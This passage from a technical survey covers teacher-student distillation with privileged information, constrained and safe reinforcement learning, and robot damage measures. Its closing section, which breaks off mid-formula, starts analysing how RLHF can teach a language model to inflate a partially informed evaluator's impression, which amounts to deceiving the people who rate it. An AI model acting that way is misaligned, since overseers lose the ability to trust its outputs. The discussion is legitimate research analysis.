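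In the experiment, Song and colleagues trained teachers with motor noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, then used DAgger to distill each into a student that had to walk with a noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with noise above 0.2 had actions that were easier to predict from the images, and their students earned more reward than the student of the teacher trained at the matching level. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

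The gain disappeared when the student's own environment had no motor noise, and the best teacher there was one trained without noise. This fits the explanation, because with deterministic dynamics the images reveal nearly everything, leaving little ambiguity to remove. Too much noise can also do harm, since it may leave no action that is safe under every disturbance and force the teacher to change its behaviour sharply between states. Song and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. It would not help in the two-door example, because no amount of motor noise makes looking useful to the teacher or makes one door right in both states.

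### Distillation against a critic that reads the state

Song and colleagues gave their reinforcement learning method no privileged information, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of using the hidden state from the effect of how it is used. In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2024) separate the two by comparing DAgger with an asymmetric actor-critic, which also uses the simulator's state in training.

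The comparison covers 16 simulated tasks: eight with robot arms, five on locomotion and balance, and three with a dexterous hand. Mu and colleagues count a task as hard if reinforcement learning needs more than four million steps to solve it even when the policy receives the state as input. They acknowledge that this threshold is not rigorous. They ran each method three times on each task.

| Measure | Result for DAgger compared with the asymmetric actor-critic |
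|---|---|
| Final performance, hard tasks | Much better |
| Final performance, easy tasks | Similar or slightly worse |
| Stability late in training | Better; the actor-critic fluctuated on some tasks and got worse on one |
| Simulated steps needed, where both methods succeed | No clear advantage, counting the teacher's training |
| Training time on the same hardware | Shorter on most tasks |

The time saving comes from training the teacher without images. Mu and colleagues suspect that the advantage on hard tasks also has to do with vision, because the actor-critic has to train its vision network with the noisy updates that exploration produces. They also found that DAgger did much better when it kept data from earlier rounds than when it trained only on the newest data.

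Marangola and colleagues kept their vision network fixed and got the opposite result. The difficulty of training a vision network may partly explain the difference, but the tasks and algorithms also differ, so a direct test would have to change only the vision network.

None of the 16 tasks requires the agent to search for hidden information. The teacher's main advantage is that it gets exact positions, while the student has to extract them from images, and the student can learn to do much of this. The results therefore support distillation when the main difficulty is perception, but they provide little evidence about tasks where the student must look for something its teacher already knows.

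## Changing the teacher or the training to suit the student

When a student has to look for something its teacher already knows, remedies include ignoring the teacher in some situations, training it differently, restricting its information, or letting the student overrule it. More answers from the same teacher will not help, nor will extra motor noise in the teacher's training.

### Imitating only where the teacher is predictable

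Adaptive Insubordination (ADVISOR), the method with which Weihs and colleagues solved Poisoned Doors, leaves the teacher unchanged. It combines the imitation loss with an ordinary reinforcement learning loss $L_{\text{RL}}$ and sets the balance separately for each situation:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi_T,\pi_S)+(1-w)\,L_{\text{RL}}\big],\qquad w=e^{-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_{\text{aux}})}$$

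Here CE is the cross-entropy. The auxiliary policy $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra output of the student's network that learns only by imitation, so it approximates the averaged policy. Where $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ predicts the teacher well, $w$ is close to 1 and the student imitates, while elsewhere $w$ is small and the student learns from reward. The constant $\alpha$ controls how sharply $w$ falls as the prediction gets worse.

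If the teacher always takes a single action, and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability $p$, the weight is $p^\alpha$. At the two doors, $p$ is 0.5 before the agent looks, so $\alpha=4$ gives a weight of about 0.06. After the agent looks, $p$ approaches 1, and so does the weight. The student therefore learns from the reward that it should look, and from the teacher which door to open.

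This works because the student can look for information in the same place where the teacher becomes unpredictable. Suppose instead that the doors were at the end of a corridor and the only sign were behind the student's starting point. The teacher would always walk forward and the auxiliary policy would predict this, so imitation would get a high weight and the reward would have little influence where the student needed to turn back.

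Weihs and colleagues compared ADVISOR with imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two. In one variant of a task that involves crossing lava, ADVISOR scored 0.80 out of 1 and every other type of method scored 0. In realistic simulated homes, agents trained with ADVISOR reached a given coordinate in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning, the best alternative. When the task was to find a named type of object, ADVISOR was well ahead after a tenth of the training (22.7% against 11.7% for the best alternative), but reinforcement learning finished slightly higher, at 31.6% against 29.9%.

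The method needs a reward and a teacher that can provide an action in any situation the student reaches. The teacher can be a fixed program, such as a route planner. The extra network output adds little computation.

### Training a teacher that the student can copy

If the teacher is a neural network, researchers can adapt its training to the student. In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (2021), Warrington and colleagues trained the two jointly, and the teacher's training included episodes controlled by the student. Weihs and colleagues note that this approach does not suit fixed teachers like theirs.

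Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, changed the teacher's objective so that it loses reward for actions the student would not predict. Their method alternates between three phases:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator and receives the reward $r-\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\hat\pi_S)$, where $\hat\pi_S$ is an estimate of the student's policy.
2. PPO updates the teacher on this reward, with $\lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\hat\pi_S)$ added to its loss.
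3. The student learns to match the teacher's internal features, and the estimate $\hat\pi_S$ learns to match the student's.

The reward penalty steers the teacher away from situations where the student would act differently, while the extra loss changes what the teacher does in the situations it visits. The estimate $\hat\pi_S$ takes the same inputs as the teacher, so the simulator has to render camera images for only some of the teacher's experience. When the task was opening a drawer with a robot arm, it rendered them in 128 of 4,096 parallel simulations.

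In the two-door example, suppose the student relearns the averaged policy whenever the teacher changes. If the teacher opens a door at once, it incurs a penalty of $0.69\lambda_1$, because the student gives the correct door a probability of only one half. Looking first loses 1 point but incurs no penalty, since the student can copy both the look and the opening that follows. The teacher therefore does better by looking first if $\lambda_1$ exceeds 1.44, however harmful the wrong door is. In the mild version, where the student scores 9.5 by guessing and 9 by looking, the same penalty would make the teacher look unnecessarily.

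The experiments include a maze where the teacher can tell lava from a safe path but the student cannot. With the modified objective, the teacher learned to walk around the maze, and its student reached the target in every test run. Messikommer and colleagues also trained a drone to avoid pillars and the robot arm to open a drawer without blocking its camera's view of the handle:

| Training method | Drone success | Drawer success |
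|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Best of three earlier methods | 35% | 63% |
| Their networks, teacher ignores the student | 38% | 61% |
| Their networks, teacher adapts to the student | 46% | 88% |

The drone result comes from three training runs, and the 8-point gain from adapting the teacher could be due to chance. However, the drone's behaviour changed as intended: the angle between its camera and its direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, so it saw more of the obstacles ahead. The drawer result is stronger. Removing the extra loss in phase 2 reduced success to 47%, and removing only the reward penalty reduced it to 74%.

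*RAIL* (short for Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning) restricts the teacher's input instead of penalising its actions. One encoder turns the teacher's observation into a vector $u$, and another turns the student's observation of the same moment into a vector $v$. For a batch of $N$ moments, the encoders minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

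averaged with the same expression with $u$ and $v$ swapped. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar vectors. The loss is low when each vector matches its partner better than it matches the others, and only information present in both observations helps with this. Two more terms pull partners closer together and stop encoder updates from changing the policy's output too abruptly.

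Reinforcement learning trains the policy on $u$, and after deployment the same policy acts on $v$. The reward must not influence the encoders, or they learn to pass on the teacher's private information. In Corners, where only the teacher observes which of four corners is the target, letting the reward influence the encoders reduced the student's success rate from 100% to 28%. When this influence was blocked, a separate network predicted the target from $u$ with 25.4% accuracy, which is about chance.

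The tests also included three other tasks. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees every neighbouring square of a grid, but the student sees only the three ahead and must turn to find obstacles. In CollectHealth, the student uses a camera to find boxes in a room. In QuarterCheetah, it controls a running robot but sees only the right half of each image. The first three columns give success rates and the last gives total reward, averaged over five training runs:

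| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Reward plus imitation of a fixed teacher | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Student-informed teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

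When the researchers gave the students the missing information, students trained with the four other teacher-based methods matched or nearly matched their teachers, so the information gap explains most of those methods' failures. The student-informed teacher also became worse at QuarterCheetah, scoring 963 compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher. The penalty weight may have caused this drop. Messikommer and colleagues found that their drawer results remained good across several weights, but the RAIL experiments needed a separate search for the weight and still showed the drop.

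A RAIL teacher no longer knows which corner is the target, so it has to learn to search by trial and error, like an agent with no teacher. Consistent with this, RAIL did no better than plain reinforcement learning in Corners and TunnelVision, where the observations are short lists of numbers, but did better in the two tasks with images. At the two doors, the teacher would learn to look, but its privileged information would not help it discover this.

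RAIL uses the original reward and needs the student's observation at every training step, so the simulator has to render all the images. Even so, training on QuarterCheetah took about four hours, compared with seven for plain reinforcement learning from images. The method does not formally guarantee that the student can reproduce the teacher.

### Limiting what the teacher knows or reveals

A designer can also remove information from the teacher by hand, as some driving research does. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid to climb and vault over obstacles using a depth camera. They chose the teacher's inputs based on what the student could infer. The teacher's actor received the robot's own body measurements, a clean scan of the terrain height and a signal for contact with the ground. The critic also received hidden quantities that the actor did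 not, which is safe because the student never imitates the critic.

This approach adds no loss term or training phase, but the designer must judge in advance what the student can infer. The terrain scan also covers a wider area than the camera, so the student must remember ground that has left its view, and it cannot recall ground it never saw.

When the teacher is a language model, its prompt can restrict how it uses privileged information. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) trained a student, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, to complete household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. The student first played by itself. The larger model GPT-4o then read the student's failed attempts along with the hidden locations of objects, and wrote better reasoning and actions for the student to learn from. GPT-4o was prompted to use the hidden information without revealing it. For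 example, if a phone was on a desk, GPT-4o could advise searching desks before drawers because phones are often on desks.

They analyse this trade-off with a bound on the student's average reward per step. In an episode of $H$ steps,

$$\frac{J(\pi_S)}{H}\;\ge\;\frac{J(\pi_T)}{H}-u\,(\epsilon+\gamma_N)$$

where $u$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake and $\gamma_N$ is the learning error that remains after $N$ rounds of DAgger. The term $\epsilon$ is the average difference between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best deployable policy. More hidden information can raise the teacher's reward, but it also tends to raise $\epsilon$. The best teacher balances the two, and Choudhury and Sodhi use the prompt to approximate it.

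To test this, they wrote five prompts that allowed GPT-4o to use progressively more hidden information, and trained a student for one round with each. Before the corrections, the student succeeded in 65.7% of unfamiliar games. Its success rate rose to 73.1% with the most restrictive prompt and 91% with the middle one, but fell to 5.2% with the most permissive. GPT-4o had begun to state hidden locations in its reasoning, and the student had no way to know them in a new game.

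After further rounds with the restricted teacher, the student succeeded in 91.8% of the games, compared with 65.7% for GPT-4o playing without hidden information. Both models are old, but the comparison between prompts does not depend on how capable they are. The student's advantage over GPT-4o was smaller on other tasks. On an online shopping task, the student scored 61.8 and GPT-4o 58.4. On a command-line coding task, a 70-billion-parameter student succeeded in 71.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 71.3%.

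The student learns by supervised fine-tuning, so the method does not need reinforcement learning, but it does need a way to recognise failed attempts. Most of the computation goes into running the student's attempts and generating long corrections. The prompt does not guarantee that the teacher keeps hidden facts out of its corrections.

### Letting the student surpass its guide

A teacher can speed up early learning even if the student should eventually act differently. Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *PriPG-RL*, used a planner that knew the obstacles in a room to train a four-legged robot that did not. The planner controlled the robot for the first 100,000 steps. The student then took over, and minimised the usual actor-critic loss plus

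$$\beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(o,a_T)-V(o)}{\tau}\right)\,\|\mu_S(o)-\mu_T\|^2$$

Here $o$ is the student's observation, $a_T$ is the planner's action, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the student's and planner's actions before a function squashes them into the allowed range. The function $\sigma$ turns the planner's estimated advantage into a weight between 0 and 1. If the critic rates the planner's action well below the student's, the weight approaches 0. If it rates the two equally, the weight is 0.5, so the pull toward the planner weakens but does not vanish. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight changes with the advantage, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength of guidance.

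In simulation, the student policy reached the goal in every test. An earlier method that also used a planner but phased out its guidance succeeded in 35% of tests, and its results varied widely across five training runs. Reinforcement learning without a planner failed. The student's paths were slightly more direct than the planner's, averaging 1.06 times the straight-line distance compared with 1.10.

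However, the six obstacles stayed in the same places throughout. The robot's observations included its own position, so the policy could memorise where to turn. The results therefore do not show that it could find hidden obstacles in a new room. The method also needs a reward, an approximate model of the robot and a planner that keeps giving advice during training.

Training on the planner's records could make the critic's estimates wrong in a task where some information really is hidden from the student. In the two-door example, a planner that sees the hazard earns 10 from every door it opens. A critic that learns from these records without seeing the hazard would estimate the value of opening either door at 10, more than the 9 available from looking. It would need data from the student's own failures to correct this estimate.

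### Learning to search from failed attempts

None of these findings rules out learning to explore from a teacher that never explores. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, do this with a method called ASTEROID. It uses no reinforcement learning for the student and, in the version for repeated attempts at one task, works as follows:

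1. Choose a hidden condition, such as which of three doors leads to the goal.
2. Let the student make one or more attempts, and record its history.
3. Let the teacher solve the same task with the hidden condition in view.
4. Train the student to predict the teacher's actions from its own earlier history and the teacher's observations so far.
5. Repeat with longer histories.

With three doors, the student first picks a door at random. If it tries door A and fails, the teacher goes to B half the time and to C the other half. The student learns to choose between B and C after failing at A, and to choose C after failing at both A and B. It needs two attempts on average to find the goal, compared with three if it guessed at random each time.

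Poddar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained student still follows the averaged policy. This policy can search well if the student's failed guesses change its belief. ASTEROID leaves the imitation gap in place but makes the student better at acting despite it.

ASTEROID also makes the student follow each guess through. In DAgger, the teacher gives a separate action at every step of the student's path, so a student halfway between two possible goals may learn to move at random. ASTEROID instead has the teacher complete the attempt. The student learns that a teacher who has started toward one goal continues toward it. At test time, the student treats its own first steps as if the teacher had taken them, so it continues toward the same goal. The same mechanism causes latching, but here it helps because the student learns to reconsider after a failed attempt. In the lighthouse corridor,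 the best deployable policy keeps to one guess until an end comes into view.

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in 11 environments, mostly with three training runs each. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a cube using only contact forces and its past actions. ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time and behaviour cloning about 48%. On a real arm with its cameras off, ASTEROID succeeded in four more trials out of ten than behaviour cloning did. When the gripper closed on nothing, the robot could rule out that position and try another.

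The student needed up to about 100 times fewer simulated steps than the reinforcement learning baselines. Training the teachers for the two main robot-arm tasks took about another eight hours each, but most of the baselines also used such teachers. In a very small grid world, reinforcement learning also found competitive search strategies, so the student's advantage depends on how hard the task is to explore. Performance fell when goals lay outside the training region, from 99% of the best possible return to 41% at the farthest distance tested.

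### When the first mistake is fatal

ASTEROID would not learn to look at the two doors. Before its first action, the student has no failed attempts to learn from, so it opens a door at random, as the averaged policy does. Forcing the student to look in some training episodes would teach it to open the safe door afterwards, but the teacher would still never recommend looking.

If the hazard stays behind the same door for many episodes and the agent survives its mistakes, this matters little. The student loses an average of 54 points in the first episode compared with an agent that looks, and nothing after that. The theory behind ASTEROID also assumes that a wrong guess affects only the episode in which the student makes it. If the hazard instead destroys the robot, looking first earns 999 points over 100 episodes, while guessing first earns 1,000 half the time and −100 otherwise, for an average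 of 450.

Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their student cannot gather information outside the teacher's behaviour, and that its exploration may be unsafe. They suggest adding explicit safety constraints and a second policy that learns the missing behaviour. In most of their tasks, a failed attempt only wastes time.

A collision ends the episode in TunnelVision, so its results give some evidence about fatal mistakes. Students that copied an ordinary teacher through behaviour cloning or DAgger succeeded in at most 15% of episodes. RAIL and plain reinforcement learning both reached 100%, because their policies learned from the reward to turn and look before moving. They could learn this by crashing repeatedly in simulation, which works only if the simulator includes the danger.

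## Safety costs and feedback computed from hidden information

A simulator that includes a danger can usually measure it exactly. For example, it can measure how close a robot comes to an obstacle or how hard a gripper presses on a wineglass, even if the deployed robot has no sensor for either. Training can turn these measurements into a penalty or a rating, which the deployed policy does not need as input. The policy must still learn to avoid the danger using its own observations.

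### Rewards with a limit on cost

It is hard to decide how many completed tasks are worth one broken glass. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore gives the agent a reward and a separate cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward $J_R$ among those whose expected total cost $J_C$ stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

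The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and changing $\lambda$ in proportion to $J_C-d$, keeping $\lambda$ at or above zero. The penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks while the policy is within it.

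Suppose opening either of the two doors now completes the task and earns 10, but opening the one with the hazard also incurs a cost of 1. Looking first still reduces the reward by 1. Guessing earns 10 at an expected cost of 0.5, while looking first earns 9 at no cost, so looking is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. If the limit on average cost is 0.1, the best policy guesses in a fifth of episodes and earns 9.2 on average. It opens the hazardous door in a tenth of episodes but still satisfies the limit, which doesn't apply to individual episodes.

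Partial observation makes costs hard to predict because the same camera image can precede a collision or a safe step. A predictor that uses only the image learns to predict their average cost. This average is correct if the agent's history contains no further information. But the history often shows something useful, such as an obstacle that left the camera's view two seconds ago, and the agent has to learn to remember it. Collisions may also be rare, which leaves few examples to learn from.

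### World models with extra sensors

A world model is a simulator learned from the agent's experience. It compresses the agent's observations so far into a vector, the latent state. It predicts the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and the next action. The policy can train on episodes that the model generates, so it needs less experience in the original environment.

Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called Scaffolder on DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm of this kind. Scaffolder trains one world model on the sensors that the robot will have after deployment and another on those plus extra sensors, such as additional cameras. One step of a generated episode works as follows:

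1. A decoder turns the privileged latent state into the observation that the robot's ordinary sensors would give.
2. The ordinary model uses this observation to update its own latent state.
3. The policy chooses an action from the ordinary latent state alone.
4. The privileged model predicts the next privileged latent state and the reward.

Scaffolder's critic takes both latent states as input, which keeps it unbiased. Scaffolder also trains an exploration policy that uses the extra sensors and collects half of the models' training episodes. The deployable policy does not imitate this exploration policy.

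Hu and colleagues tested Scaffolder on ten simulated robot tasks. They scored DreamerV3 without the extra sensors as 0, and DreamerV3 with those sensors in both training and testing as 1. Scaffolder's median score was 0.79, although it had the extra sensors only in training. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a block using touch and joint sensors. The policy learned to sweep the arm across the table in a spiral until it touched the block.

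The blind policy learned this search from reward, since the exploration policy could see the block and did not need to search. A version of DreamerV3 that also imitated a privileged teacher tended to do badly in tasks like this, where the teacher had much more information than the student. When Hu and colleagues removed parts of Scaffolder, they found that the exploration policy mattered most for finding the block, probably because it supplied examples of successful grasps. The privileged critic mattered most for rotating a cube by touch, and the privileged world model for jumping over unseen hurdles.

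### Adding a safety cost

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, applied privileged world models to constrained reinforcement learning. One of their two models learns from the robot's camera images, which measure 64 by 64 pixels. The other learns from privileged information, such as the relative positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. This information affects the policy in three ways:

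- An extra encoder computes a latent state from the image and the privileged information together. A KL loss pulls this state and the ordinary latent state toward each other, so that the ordinary state captures whatever the images reveal about the hidden quantities. Huang and colleagues call this representation alignment.
- The networks that predict reward and cost in generated episodes use privileged information, which makes the penalties more accurate.
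- One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. Both read the ordinary and the privileged latent states.

The two models run in parallel for 15 steps using the same actions, so there is no need to decode an observation from the privileged state, as Scaffolder does. A Lagrange multiplier then balances the two critics' estimates. After training, the robot uses only the policy and the image-based model.

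The main comparison is with SafeDreamer, which combines DreamerV3 with a Lagrange multiplier but uses no privileged information. These are the averages over three tasks from a benchmark called Guard, in which simulated four-legged and humanoid robots have to reach a goal:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer, no privileged information | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 |
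| Distillation from a privileged teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 | 21.5 |
| Scaffolder with a Lagrange multiplier | 3.38 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 |

Huang and colleagues report a 136% improvement in performance over SafeDreamer, with 28% more training time. The 136% refers to reward alone, and the average cost was 8% higher. On Guard, privileged information therefore helped the robots reach more goals at about the same level of danger. The humanoid's cost was above 10 with every method.

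Distillation earned the least reward and incurred almost three times SafeDreamer's cost, as one would expect if the teacher steered around hazards that its student could not see. It also did worse on most tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots and vehicles navigate among hazards:

| Task | Distillation: reward | Distillation: cost | PIGDreamer: reward | PIGDreamer: cost |
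|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 6.59 | 4.54 | 11.61 | 1.31 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.74 | 3.08 | 17.37 | 0.93 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 10.21 | 3.47 | 10.99 | 1.17 |
| PointPush1 | 12.26 | 12.37 | 17.10 | 1.15 |
| PointButton1 | 6.77 | 11.12 | 5.97 | 2.01 |

PIGDreamer's average cost here was 1.3, compared with 6.9 for distillation. It earned more reward than SafeDreamer overall across the five tasks, but not on PointButton1, which has moving objects. Even an agent that kept its privileged information after training did no better on that task, so the chosen information was probably not useful there.

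However, the paper's cost figures are inconsistent. In another comparison, with older algorithms, PIGDreamer has an average cost of 6.0 on four of the same tasks, including 12.5 on PointButton1. This average is well above PIGDreamer's limit of 2, though far below the older algorithms' averages of 25 to 39 under a looser limit of 25. Huang and colleagues describe the costs as near zero, which is true only of the first set of figures.

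Without representation alignment, the method did only slightly better than with no privileged information. The privileged critics and predictors therefore contributed little by themselves, and most of the gain came from teaching the image-based model what to infer.

### A value that no deployable policy can reach

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why privileged information should make an agent better and safer. They compare two optimal values for a belief $b$. The symmetric value $V^*_{\text{sym}}(b)$ belongs to the best policy that acts on the belief. The asymmetric value averages the optimal values of the individual states:

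$$V^*_{\text{asym}}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,V^*(s),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The inequality $V^*_{\text{asym}}(b)\ge V^*_{\text{sym}}(b)$ holds for every belief, as the paper proves, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that asymmetric training gives better policies. The maximum inside $V^*(s)$ allows a different action for each hidden state, which only an agent that sees the state can choose. In the original two-door puzzle, the asymmetric value is 10, but no deployable policy can exceed the symmetric value of 9.

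The same inequality has been applied to costs, to conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. But the formula takes a maximum, so the cost value describes an agent that causes as much harm as it can. A safe agent minimises cost, which reverses the inequality. Suppose a hazard with a cost of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent has to open one. An agent that can't see the hazard has an expected cost of 0.5, while one that can see it incurs no cost. The state-based value therefore underestimates the danger to the agent that can't see it.

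Another theoretical argument is that a critic needs fewer updates when it learns one value per state. An exact value function over beliefs consists of linear pieces, and with three actions and two observations there can be up to 3, 27 and 2,187 of them after one, two and three steps. The state-based value is simpler only because it leaves out any benefit from gathering information.

These problems do not affect the algorithm itself. PIGDreamer's critics read both latent states, but they estimate the reward and cost of the policy being trained, not those of an agent that sees everything. Baisero and Amato's result implies that accurate critics of this kind do not overestimate or underestimate the expected cost on average. The support for the method comes from its experiments, which show a clearer gain in reward than in safety.

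### Physical safety for robot arms

A robot arm's cameras usually show most of the objects it has to handle, so a student has a better chance of inferring what a privileged safety signal depends on. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses exact object positions and orientations to make an already trained diffusion policy safer. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and gradually removes noise until a sequence of arm movements remains.

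Wu and colleagues define three costs. One measures how far the target point on an object lies from the line along which the gripper approaches, since a gripper that comes in off-centre may poke the object. Another measures misalignment between two objects, such as a bottle's mouth and the cup below it. The third measures whether the gripper is turned the wrong way. If $\mu$ is the original policy and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of cost $c_k$, the target policy is

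$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k\lambda_k\,c_k(s,a)\Big)$$

If the original policy is equally likely to make two movements, with costs of 0 and 1, a weight of 2 reduces the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%. The formula makes safe movements more likely, but it cannot add movements that the original policy could not make.

Training repeats the following steps:

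1. The current policy attempts the tasks, and the program records what happens.
2. The program computes the direction in which each recorded movement would have to change to lower its cost, and shifts the output of the denoising network that way. This shifted output acts as the teacher.
3. The policy learns to match it using only the robot's ordinary sensors.
4. The program increases the strength of the costs a little and returns to step 1.

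The costs need to increase gradually. When Wu and colleagues applied the full costs from the start, success on the two tasks they examined fell close to zero. The method uses no task reward, so nothing in training could restore the lost skills.

These are the averages over seven simulated two-armed tasks, including pouring water and stacking blocks. An attempt counts as safe if the gripper never pokes an object and no object falls or topples:

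| Original policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Success and safety rates improved for every policy, but even the safest policy still violated a rule in 35% of attempts. A robot that never touches anything would also count as safe, so a high safety rate doesn't show that a policy completes its task. For Diffusion Policy, the two average rates show only that between 38% and 65% of attempts after training were both successful and safe.

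On four of the tasks, Wu and colleagues compared PACT with PPO, using the same costs and amount of experience. PPO raised the average safe rate from 36% to 42%, while PACT raised it to 71%. PACT uses the cost's gradient, which indicates how to correct each movement, whereas PPO uses only the cost of each attempt. PACT's advantage therefore depends on a cost with a usable gradient, which a record of whether a glass broke would not provide.

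Wu and colleagues prove that distillation recovers the target policy exactly, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. The proof assumes that the teacher and the student receive the same state $s$, so it does not apply when the cameras do not show where an object is. In that case, the student learns an average of the teacher's corrections. The method also changes the weights $\lambda_k$ only through the planned increase, not to meet a specified safety limit.

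On a real robot, an extra depth camera and vision models provide the hidden state during training and are not needed afterward. In four tasks with 25 trials each, including moving eggs and placing a heat sink on a graphics card, the safe rate improved by 36.0% and average task progress by 36.8%.

Measured states contain errors, so Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden state in simulated training. The benefits persisted with noise of up to 12% of the state's magnitude, or about 2 cm. But random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. The test does not show how well the method would work with consistent errors, such as those from a badly calibrated camera that places every object 2 cm too far to the left.

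### Measuring damage in household tasks

The costs in PACT describe geometry and do not measure force, heat or spilled water. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added a general measure of damage to two existing robot simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some when forces, temperatures or contact with liquid exceed what it can withstand. For forces, the loss at each step is

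$$d_{\text{mech}}=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-\mathcal E,\;0\big)$$

$F_\parallel$ is the contact force along the direction of the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and $F_\perp$ is the rest of the contact force, as when a gripper squeezes something in place. The other symbols are settings for each object. A wineglass has a threshold $\mathcal E$ of 15 and a scale $\Lambda$ of 100, so a combined load of 16 destroys it in one step. The robot has a threshold of 70 and a scale of 0.2, so a load of 80 reduces its health by only 2 points.

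Balaji and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it safely. They tested GR00T N1, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, on eight tasks without further training. It completed 60% of attempts on average, but only 11% without damage. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but safely in only 4%. The exact percentages depend on hand-set thresholds, but a benchmark that checks only whether the door is open would count the unsafe attempts as successes too.

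In their reinforcement learning experiments, they subtracted the damage from the reward, using a fixed weight:

| Task | How training started | Safe completion without damage penalty | Safe completion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | From an imitation policy that stayed fixed while training changed its starting noise | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | From an imitation policy | 20% | 100% |
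| Set down a plate | From scratch | almost 0% | over 80% |

The plate task gives the clearest comparison, because both policies were trained from scratch and only one received the penalty. With the task reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate, which was the fastest way to get it to the counter. In the cup task, the baseline is the imitation policy before any reinforcement learning, so part of the gain could come from the additional training.

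The damage signal can also improve imitation. People first demonstrated the tasks in simulation, where their mistakes broke no real objects. A policy trained on all the demonstrations of wiping a counter completed the task in every attempt, but safely in only 35%. Removing demonstrations that caused damage made policies safer on all five tasks in the experiment. On a real arm, Balaji and colleagues compared a policy trained on data filtered this way with one trained on demonstrations from people who had received no damage feedback. Over 20 trials each, the filtered policy behaved unsafely in 15% and the other in 75%, with similar completion rates.

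### Accidents during training

A method can cause many accidents during training and still produce a safe final policy. Huang and colleagues measured PIGDreamer's results after four million training steps. Its Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.01 and rises only when the safety cost exceeds the limit, so the agent typically has to behave dangerously before the penalty is strong enough to stop it. In the experiments by Balaji and colleagues, the robots learned from the damage they caused, and the damage fell gradually. These accidents are harmless in a simulator, but training a real robot the same way would break objects such as cups.

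PACT starts from a policy that already has some skill, which should avoid the wildest early mistakes. But a real robot still has to collect its first data by handling eggs and computer parts with the original, less safe policy. Wu and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, no round of training raises the expected weighted cost. The proof averages over situations that the previous policy reached, so it does not cover new ones that the updated policy reaches.

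Privileged information could make training itself safer. An exploration policy like Scaffolder's, which sees the hazards, might collect data with fewer collisions than one that cannot. Hu and colleagues measured only their robots' task performance, so their results do not show whether this happens.

### Evaluators who see too little

A language model may have information that the people rating its outputs lack. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, usually through a reward model that predicts their judgements. If an evaluator sees only part of what happened, the model learns to improve the evaluator's impression of what happened.

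Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in an episode, $G(\tau)$ its true value and $o$ what the evaluator observed. The evaluator's belief $B(\tau\mid o)$ gives the probability of each possible course of events, and the resulting score is

$$\sum_\tau B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau)$$

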